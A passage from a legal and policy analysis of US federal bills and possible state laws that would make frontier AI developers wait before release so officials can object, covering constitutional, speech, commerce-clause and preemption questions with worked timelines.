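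The bill goes beyond the state laws for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization would report at least every six months. A company that got a bad report would have to describe its response but could keep releasing models.

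Section 8 is where the bill could hold a model back. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has two stages:

1. A provisional order takes effect as soon as Commerce serves it, and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The developer must get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk is too urgent.
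2. A final order lasts 90 days and needs written findings. The Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, with new findings each time.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on October 1, 2027, the day of the planned release. The developer would have until October 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A final order issued on November 10 would run to February 8, 2028. Courts could not review the provisional order before then, except on constitutional grounds. A hold as long as the 18-day export controls on Anthropic's models in June could therefore begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it.

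The word "imminent" may also limit the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and, as in the state laws, a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, the risk has to be present even if the disaster is not near, so the Secretary could act against a model that was merely ready for release. A court might well read more urgency into the phrase because the section is about emergencies.

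Officials would still have to find out in time. They would get summaries of the risks from internal use about every three months, and a verification organization that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. But a model's report could arrive on the day of its release, as it can in California.

One smaller provision would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the Anthropic case, although a future Secretary could say that an export-control letter was based on foreign espionage instead, and a judge would have to decide whether that was the real reason. Another provision would let Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. That is the wrong direction, because developers are already building frontier models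 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Another bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, relies on emergency powers alone. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous one, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office.

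### The Senate draft nobody has published

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated the proposal with the best chance of passing in 2026, but its text was never made public. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill as reported would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

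A power to block a *release* suggests that officials would decide beforehand, which would require either a waiting period or very good early warning. The reported terms include neither, and negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

| Proposal | Trigger | Time before release | Who decides | If officials stay silent |
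|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner, 2026) | Dangerous abilities | At least 21 days | Nobody; the NSA advises | Release may go ahead |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | More than 10^26 operations | Review of up to 90 days, with no express hold | A new Commerce office | Release may go ahead |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | More than 10^26 | No fixed time | The Energy Department tests but cannot refuse | Release may go ahead if the developer takes part |
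| FRONTIER Act (2026) | More than 10^26 | None, unless there is an emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce | Release may go ahead |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (2026) | The most advanced capabilities | Not public | Under negotiation | Not public |

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than any of these bills. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal agency and certification of new models, which sounds like licensing. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development altogether.

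### What companies and advocates proposed

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would review models for up to 30 days before release. As with Executive Order 14409, "up to" sets only a maximum. The review would impose a waiting period only if a developer had to hold the model until the body finished or the 30 days ran out.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law relies on severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and conditions on government procurement. A procurement condition can keep a model out of federal offices while everyone else uses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important of these requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. This criticism applies even more strongly to an objection window, because officials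 would have to use those methods before a deadline.

Anthropic wants a transparent statutory process for blocking unsafe models. This could be an objection window, but it could also be emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no law requires adequate safety practices. A law requiring them would give an authority a ground for objecting, but the authority would still need time to object.

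### Why none has passed

A popular explanation is that Congress can't agree on whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision limiting state AI laws from Trump's tax bill, although the provision was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes the defeat to Republican opposition.

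Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft in June that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and that the plan had already brought Trahan significant pushback. The shorter FRONTIER Act would still displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, calls this a "bold bet" and notes that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections.

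But the fight over state laws can't explain what happened to the bills that came closest to a waiting period. Neither the 2024 bill nor the 21-day section of Warner's bill has a clause overriding state law. The 2024 bill ran out of time soon after it was introduced.

Cruz's opposition better explains some of the failures. In 2024 he held up several AI measures, including one to write NIST's AI Safety Institute into law. The measures had broad support in both parties and from industry, but he saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). IAPP's *A view from DC* describes him as considering even testing regimes unnecessary at best, and quotes him calling guidance documents "something out of Orwell". He now chairs the committee that has the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

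Yet by September 2026 the same senator was negotiating a bill that would let the government block models, so he evidently did not oppose every form of that power. The dispute was reportedly over who would run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had her own concerns about the draft, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a wider disagreement over how far the bill should go. Newsquawk (2026), relaying Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold.

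Republican leaders outside the talks saw little reason to hurry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would not act before a recess lasting past Election Day. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". He objected to strong regulation in general, which he said would bankrupt AI companies, and would presumably have objected to a 21-day wait as well.

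Public argument about the wait itself is hard to find. Opponents objected to regulation, to government testing or to the loss of state laws, and supporters mostly argued for testing. A senator could favor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill without having a view on whether 21 days is too long. These failures therefore don't prove that Congress considered a waiting period and rejected it.

### After the November elections

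On September 10, sources told Semafor that the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill was the only one with a chance before 2027 and might appear within a week. By September 16, the window to act before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to come in the lame-duck session between the elections and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

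That session was under way in early December, and Congress had not enacted a waiting period. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that hasn't passed lapses then. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but they will need new bill numbers and committee referrals. In the House, Lieu had already asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if their party won control. Such a committee could give the subject more attention, but it would have to start with hearings. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, with no federal law to override them.

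## What would a US law need in order to create an objection window?

Any bill in the next Congress would first have to give an agency the power to make developers wait. An agency could not safely claim that power under an older law, because the Supreme Court has become much less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes.

### A clear grant from Congress

The main obstacle is the major questions doctrine. As the Congressional Research Service (2022) summarized it, an agency must point to "clear congressional authorization" for a claimed power if the power's history, breadth and importance make it extraordinary. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the agency's power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it force a nationwide move away from coal.

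The government could argue that a 30-day wait for a handful of companies is not a major question. It would be a smaller intervention than the vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans that the Court blocked in 2022. But the justices treat a lack of precedent as a warning sign, and no agency has used the Defense Production Act's reporting section to hold back a product.

Emergency powers are not an easy way around this. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the President impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, and they refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. The other three reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way, so an agency with a weak textual argument could lose under either approach.

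The ruling concerned taxes and did not affect the Act's other powers. One of them looks useful for an objection window, because it lets the President "block during the pendency of an investigation" certain transactions. But this power covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so it usually wouldn't apply to a US company selling a model to Americans.

Congress also has to be explicit about which decisions it is leaving to the agency. Until 2024, courts often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still respect discretion that Congress has delegated. If a statute covers "dangerous models" without defining the term, a judge will decide what "dangerous" means. Congress could instead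 cover models that meet a test "the authority sets by rule". The authority would then choose the test, and a judge would check that it stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, meaning a general policy and boundaries on the agency's power. The Supreme Court kept this fairly lenient test by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a telephone subsidy fund whose private administrator prepares financial projections for the Federal Communications Commission. The commission has 14 days to change the resulting charge before it counts as approved, and the Court found that the commission remained in control. An AI authority could similarly let outside laboratories test models and recommend objections, as long as officials decided whether to object.

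### A minimal statute, clause by clause

The periods in this outline are illustrative, but each clause does a separate job.

| Clause | A minimal version | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Models that pass a published danger line on set tests | Companies can't tell whether to file |
| Complete notice | A closed list of documents, plus access for testing; exempt from public-records requests | Officials can keep the clock from starting by asking for more |
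| Clock | 30 days from receipt, with one pause of up to 10 days for a question | Repeated questions turn the window into a licence |
| Standard for objecting | A substantial likelihood that release would materially contribute to a listed catastrophe, despite the safeguards | Officials can object to anything, and a judge has no test to apply |
| Burden of proof | On the government | The developer has to prove that nothing terrible will happen |
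| Silence | The release may go ahead, and officials keep their power to act later | An understaffed authority blocks every model |
| Emergency extension | A judge may add up to 14 days if serious new evidence arrives late | Officials object just to buy time |
| Penalties | Daily fines tied to revenue, and a court order to withdraw the model | Early release becomes a business expense |
| Funding | Filing fees that the authority may spend, plus a fixed appropriation | The deadline passes with the notice unread |
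| Court review | The government sues within seven days of objecting, and a judge rules within 30 days | The delay can outlast the model's commercial life |

The danger line has to be public, partly because courts can strike down vague laws. In February 2026, the Third Circuit federal appeals court upheld the wording of a New Jersey law on computer files for 3D-printing guns (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*), because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact. Whether a model reaches a given score on a published test would also be a question of fact. A ban on releasing "unsafe" models would give developers much less guidance, and a classified threshold like the one in Executive Order 14409 would be worse if fines depended on it.

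Training compute could still trigger a notice before there is a model to test. The statute also needs to define which companies it covers. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as a company that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. That definition would cover a well-funded start-up with modest sales, which the $500 million revenue test in the state laws can miss.

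The same bill has a workable definition of a change that would restart the process. It covers a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. Routine updates to a chatbot would not need another notice. A developer that had cleared a model for use on its own servers would have to file again before letting people download it.

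The contents of the notice raise a smaller constitutional problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and they see California as an early test. A confidential file of test results should be easier to defend than a compulsory public statement, because the company doesn't have to tell the public anything. The law should therefore require the company to report facts, but not its opinions about whether its work is good for society.

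Fines need to scale with the size of the company. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a fine of $100,000 a day would be less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. Published weights can't be retrieved, however large the fine, so a judge should also be able to block a threatened release.

### Rules, decisions and who makes them

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, the authority would normally have to publish a proposed rule on test methods or the notice form, take public comments and respond to the important ones. It would not need to take public comments on each model, because the Act treats individual decisions differently from general rules.

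Rulemaking is slow. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its first rules, and a rule raising its thresholds could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. A developer might release two models in that second period alone. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider rulemaking procedures the largest legal obstacle to requiring government approval for AI models. Congress could reduce the delay by writing a first set of tests into the statute, so that the objection window works from the start, and by letting the authority update them through a faster process with a short comment period. The statute would have to authorize that process expressly, because courts read the existing exceptions for urgent rules narrowly.

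#### Making an objection reviewable

A developer can generally challenge an agency's action in court only once the action is final. Under *Bennett v. Spear*, a 1997 Supreme Court decision, that means the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A question from staff would probably fail that test even if it stopped the clock, so the developer probably couldn't challenge the pause. That is another reason to allow only one pause and cap its length. An objection that extends the hold and is signed by the head of the authority is much more likely to count as final. The statute should state that such an objection is final, because the government might otherwise argue that the real decision comes later, in court.

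The authority also needs a written record that includes the notice, its own test results, the company's answers and the reasons for objecting. Courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, and they can reject a decision that ignores an important part of the problem. Officials who object because a model helps with biological weapons should be able to show what the model did in the tests, how the safeguards performed and why a smaller restriction would not be enough. If some of that is classified, the company needs a summary detailed enough for it to answer the objection.

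The Fifth Amendment also requires due process before the federal government takes away liberty or property. Mark and Scher think due process poses a small risk to approval rules, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and from when. This is fairly easy with an objection window, because the developer gains a right to release the model when the window closes and is entitled to a timely decision until then. Officials should also give the developer the evidence against the model and a chance to respond before they object, unless the danger is too urgent.

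#### Could the authority be independent?

Developers might reasonably worry that a President would use objections to punish a company he disliked. Congress used to address such worries by creating commissions whose members the President could fire only for a good reason. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, so the President must be able to remove the people in charge. An AI authority would plainly be enforcing a law against private parties too. The Court upheld similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of that body's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would not share.

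Congress could still require a minimum number of members for a decision, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can slow an agency or stop it from acting. With an objection window, that would mostly help developers. If a President fired two members and left the authority unable to vote, each window would expire without an objection and every model could be released.

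Letting a release proceed when officials don't object protects developers from a hostile or paralyzed authority, but it doesn't protect anyone else from a President who wants models released. A court can check whether an objection is justified, but it can't easily make officials raise one.

### Is releasing a model speech?

If releasing an AI model counts as speech, a mandatory waiting period is a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before anyone has heard it, and courts presume such bars are unconstitutional. The existing cases mostly concern ordinary computer code, and courts have not all ruled the same way.

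The best-known case began with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused permission for both the source code and the paper explaining it. Bernstein sued, and the district court held that both were speech, as Lawfare recounts. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed that encryption source code was expressive when cryptographers used it to explain their ideas to each other. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

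In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code generally, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech between programmers but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. Both courts applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have an important reason for a law and a reasonably close fit between that reason and the law.

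The Third Circuit's 2026 gun-file ruling is less favorable to developers. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that coverage can't be assumed because some code only makes a machine work. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. The court listed relevant factors, including the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. It upheld the dismissal of the case because the complaint contained too little of this information.

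Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered without such extra proof. It filed the petition on August 10, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). Edwards reported in late September that the Court had told New Jersey to respond (*SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, 2026). A ruling for the company would make any law on published weights harder to defend.

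#### Published weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Weights are billions of numbers that no person can read as an explanation, and most people who download them do so to run the model. Under the Third Circuit's approach, weights therefore look like functional code.

One part of their argument is shaky. They write that the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is speech. According to the Third Circuit, the *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on that because it had no evidence about how people used object code to communicate. The court in *Corley* even presumed that object code could be protected when one programmer sends it to another. A university group that published weights so that other researchers could study how the model represents ideas would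 therefore have a decent claim, and a stronger one than a company that published the same file for customers to build products on.

A statute can exempt papers, lectures and descriptions of methods to avoid the version of Bernstein's challenge that is easiest to make. The window would then delay the release of the working model, but its developers could still explain it.

#### Hosted models

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, users receive its answers but not its weights, so the legal question is whether the First Amendment protects those answers. *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) calls this "an unsettled legal question". In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output was speech, according to *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*. Other judges don't have to follow that early trial court ruling.

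TechFreedom, which generally opposes technology regulation, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, arguing that most current proposals restrict speech because of its content. Such laws face strict scrutiny, so the government must show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. Even a judge who doubted that a model counts as a speaker might accept that its users have a right to receive information.

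A developer can more easily call an objection censorship if officials object to information the model provides, such as how to make a pathogen. If they object because the model can break into computer networks on its own, they are regulating something the model does.

### Could a window survive as a prior restraint?

The Supreme Court has allowed some systems of advance review, and the conditions come from a dispute over film censorship. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censorship board. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court threw out his conviction because the state's procedure lacked three safeguards:

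- The censor may hold a film only for a short, fixed period before going to court.
- A court must be able to decide promptly.
- The censor must bring the case and prove that the law does not protect the film.

A short wait for every covered model would not by itself invalidate the law, since harmless films also had to go through review. Merger law already works similarly, because the agencies must sue to stop a deal. A drug-style hold, in which the regulator's own order stays in force until the company wins an appeal, would not meet the third condition, so the outline above requires the government to sue.

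How short is short? In 1968 the Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance that took 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. In 1971 it saved a customs law on obscene imports by reading in a limit of 14 days to start a case and 60 more to finish it. The outline allows at most

30 days for review + 10 for a pause + 7 to sue = 47 days

before the government has to file. That is just inside the period the Court rejected and more than three times the one it accepted. The government would say that a censor can watch a film in two hours, while testing a model takes weeks. A cautious drafter would still cut the review to 21 days, which brings the total to 38.

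Mark and Scher expect courts to allow approval rules as an administrative restraint even if models count as speech. An objection window should be easier to defend than the licensing Mark and Scher studied, because the developer could release the model if the government did not object in time.

The case against it starts with the fact that the *Freedman* censors were looking for obscenity, a category of speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. A judge can watch a film and decide whether it qualifies. No such category covers dangerous models, so a court might apply the stricter test for classic prior restraints, under which the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think a scheme for classifying AI research would face that test. Officials could rarely meet it on the first day of a waiting period, when they have just received the file.

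The government has a strong reason to act before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Its case is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can point to a less restrictive option, which is to allow the release and let a judge order the model off the servers if it proves dangerous. The government could reply that a user may learn something catastrophic in an afternoon, but that argument justifies a waiting period only for a few severe dangers.

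An objection window looks legally defensible for weights published as a product, and less so for weights published as research. For hosted models, its defensibility depends heavily on how courts come to treat AI output. Congress should set separate waiting periods for published weights and hosted models, and add a severability clause so that if a court struck down one period, the other would remain in force.

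### A worked case

Suppose this law, with the 30-day review, is in force in 2027. The developer from the earlier example finishes its tests on September 10 and wants to release its model on October 1, both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. The tests put the model above the danger line.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Effect on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, September 10 | The developer files a complete notice | 30 days start, ending October 10 |
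| Wednesday, September 22 | The authority asks how the model performs on biological-weapons tests with its safeguards removed | Stops with 18 days left |
| Monday, September 27 | The developer sends the results | Restarts, ending October 15 |
| Wednesday, October 13 | The authority objects in writing: the model gives expert-level help once someone strips out the safeguards, which anyone with the weights could do | The hold lasts until October 20 unless the government sues |
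| Monday, October 18 | The government sues in federal court in Washington | The judge has until November 17 |
| Friday, November 12 | The judge allows the hosted service, because the filters work and the developer can switch it off, but bars publication of the weights | The hold on the service ends |
| Monday, November 15 | The developer appeals the order on the weights | The appeals court has 30 days, until December 15 |
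| Friday, December 10 | The appeals court upholds the order | The developer may file a new notice if it changes the model |

The hosted service starts six weeks late, mostly because of the objection, which the government then failed to justify for that service. If the authority had not objected, the developer could have released both versions on October 16, or on October 11 if the authority had also asked no questions.

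The developer could have kept its October 1 date by filing on August 31, but it hadn't finished testing by then. A company that knew about the window would probably plan to finish testing a month before launch, and would ask its own staff about missing safeguards before officials did.

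## Could a US state impose a waiting period on its own?

States have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety, so California, unlike a federal agency, would not need permission from Congress to make AI developers wait. A developer could still argue that the waiting period interfered with interstate trade or that federal law displaced it. The developer could also make the free-speech arguments that a federal objection window would face.

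As the law stood in early December 2026, a carefully drafted state waiting period would probably survive the first two arguments for models that developers run on their own servers, but it would be harder to defend for models with downloadable weights.

### Three tests for a state law

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct that commerce too much, even where Congress has passed no law. This inferred rule is called the dormant commerce clause, and challengers usually rely on three tests:

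- **Discrimination.** Does the law favor the state's own businesses over competitors from elsewhere? Such laws rarely survive.
- **Control of conduct elsewhere.** Does the law in effect govern sales in other states?
- **Excessive burden.** If the law treats everyone alike, is its burden on interstate commerce still "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits?

The third test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order that required a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, although the grower could pack them more efficiently elsewhere.

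### What the pork case left standing

California's Proposition 12 bans in-state sales of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to lie down or turn around in. The ban applies even if the pigs live in another state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on producers elsewhere. Two farm groups sued. They conceded that the law did not discriminate, so they had to rely on the other two tests, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them on both in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

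The farm groups based their argument about control on older cases about milk, liquor and beer prices. In one, Connecticut had required out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states. The Court explained that all of those laws had protected local businesses. It refused to read the cases as an "almost per se" ban on state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. The four justices who dissented from the result also rejected that reading.

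On burden, the justices split into four groups.

| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs against these benefits? | Had the farm groups described a substantial burden? | Result they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the case continue |

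The farm groups lost by five votes to four, as SCOTUSblog's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* records. Six justices thought judges could weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the burden in this case was substantial, but only four held both views. The *Pike* test therefore survives, and a developer can still challenge a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike. The developer would first have to show a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and the Court urged "extreme caution" in striking such laws down.

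### A 30-day rule for Californians

Suppose California requires developers to send the state their test results 30 days before they release a frontier model to people in California. If the developer in the running example files on September 10, 2027, it can't serve Californians until October 11. It can either launch elsewhere on October 1 as planned and exclude Californians for ten days, or delay the launch everywhere.

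The rule would not discriminate against out-of-state companies, because it would treat a company from Seattle the same as one from San Francisco. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so local companies would bear much of the cost, which was not true of California's pork law. Exempting California start-ups would remove that advantage.

#### Is it control of other states' commerce?

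A California waiting period for a hosted model probably wouldn't regulate sales in other states, because the developer can screen customers by billing address and by the apparent location of their internet connection. That is easier than checking nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June 2026. Some Californians would get around the screen, so the law should require only reasonable measures. If the developer delays the launch nationwide because a single launch is simpler, the law would affect sales in Nevada without regulating them, and after *Ross* that isn't enough to invalidate it.

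Weights are different because anyone can copy them. Once a developer posts the file for people in Nevada, Californians will have it within minutes. If California holds the developer responsible for those copies, the developer's only safe course is to withhold the file everywhere until the waiting period ends, so California would decide when a Nevadan may download a file from a company in Washington State.

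In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois waiting period that required companies to notify the state 20 days before making certain takeover offers. Officials could call a hearing in that time and block an offer they found unfair, which made the law very close to an objection window. It could apply even if none of the target's shareholders lived in Illinois. The Court held that the burden on a national market outweighed the local benefits. Five years later, in *CTS v. Dynamics*, it upheld an Indiana law that could in practice delay a takeover by up to 50 days but covered only corporations chartered in Indiana with many shareholders there.

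California should therefore apply its rule only when a developer offers a model to Californians, not when other people bring copies into the state. This limit would make a waiting period for releasing model weights easier to defend but nearly useless.

#### Is the burden excessive?

The developer would say that ten days is a long time to lose when rivals are launching, and that other states would add waits of their own. But the waits would overlap, so the longest one would determine the launch date. If New York chose 45 days, the developer could file in both states on September 10 and launch nationally on October 26. Fifty different forms and sets of tests would be a heavier burden than overlapping waits, and the worst case would be two states demanding incompatible safeguards.

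On the other side, preventing mass casualties is a more important local benefit than the welfare of pigs, and a more ordinary goal for a state. But a wait that applies only in California doesn't protect Californians very well, because somebody in Nevada could use the model on October 1 to attack a hospital in Los Angeles.

California could answer that most developers would delay everywhere rather than lose such a large market. This would make the benefit more convincing, but it would also support the complaint that California was setting the launch date for the whole country, since the rule protects Californians mainly to the extent that it delays releases elsewhere. Under *Ross*, effects outside the state don't invalidate a law by themselves, but a judge applying *Pike* would still count them as part of the burden. California would also need staff to read the file, because a waiting period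 would have almost no benefit to weigh against that burden if nobody checked anything during it.

A duty to publish a report raises few of these problems. A developer can satisfy several states with similar laws by posting one report on its website. It can still launch on the day it chose, so it has no reason to exclude anybody. A court would have very little burden to weigh against the law's benefit, even if that benefit were modest.

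### Preemption needs a federal law

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law in three ways. In express preemption, Congress explicitly bars states from regulating something, as it did for airline fares in the Airline Deregulation Act. In field preemption, federal regulation is so thorough that courts conclude Congress left no room for state law. In conflict preemption, a company can't obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

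All three kinds of preemption require federal law, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute. No clause overrides state law, no federal system occupies the field, and no federal duty would become impossible to perform because of a 30-day wait. Cooperation under Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models is voluntary, so a developer could cooperate and also comply with a California waiting period.

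A later federal law could override a state waiting period even without an express preemption clause. In *Edgar*, three justices also thought that the Illinois notice period obstructed federal takeover law, because Congress had considered requiring advance notice and left it out. If Congress enacted Senator Warner's proposal for 21 days of government access and California required a 30-day wait, a developer could comply with both by waiting 30 days. But the developer might argue that California's longer wait upset the balance Congress had struck by choosing 21 days.

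### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress came closest to blocking a state waiting period in 2025. In May, the House passed a tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, including any waiting period, for ten years. The Senate voted almost unanimously in July to remove a revised version. According to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, House Republican leaders considered adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill that November. Congress passed that bill without one.

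President Trump then acted against state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging those laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. A January 2026 memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeated Trump's complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

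The task force can't cancel a state law. The Commerce Department identifies a law and refers it, the Justice Department sues, and a court has to grant an injunction, according to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Commerce missed its 90-day deadline to list onerous state laws.

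The Federal Trade Commission offered another theory in July 2026, when it sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The theory also fits a waiting period poorly, because the statement concerns the accuracy of AI and a wait wouldn't change a model's answers.

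In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That argument is reasonable to put to Congress but would be weaker in court, because the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's restrictions on pork sales in 2023 even though the pork trade is also interstate.

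#### Which bills would stop a state delay?

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Effect on a 30-day state wait |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, for three years | Probably barred |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Almost certainly barred |
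| Trahan's revised approach, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Would probably stand |
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, 2026 | None expressly | Would stand unless a court found a conflict |

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft of the Great American AI Act would have left states free to regulate the use and deployment of models, so California could have argued that a waiting period regulates deployment. But the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, listed California's law on publishing training-data summaries among the laws the draft would displace. If a duty to publish a summary counts as regulating development, a duty to send the state a file on an unreleased model surely does too. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier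 laws.

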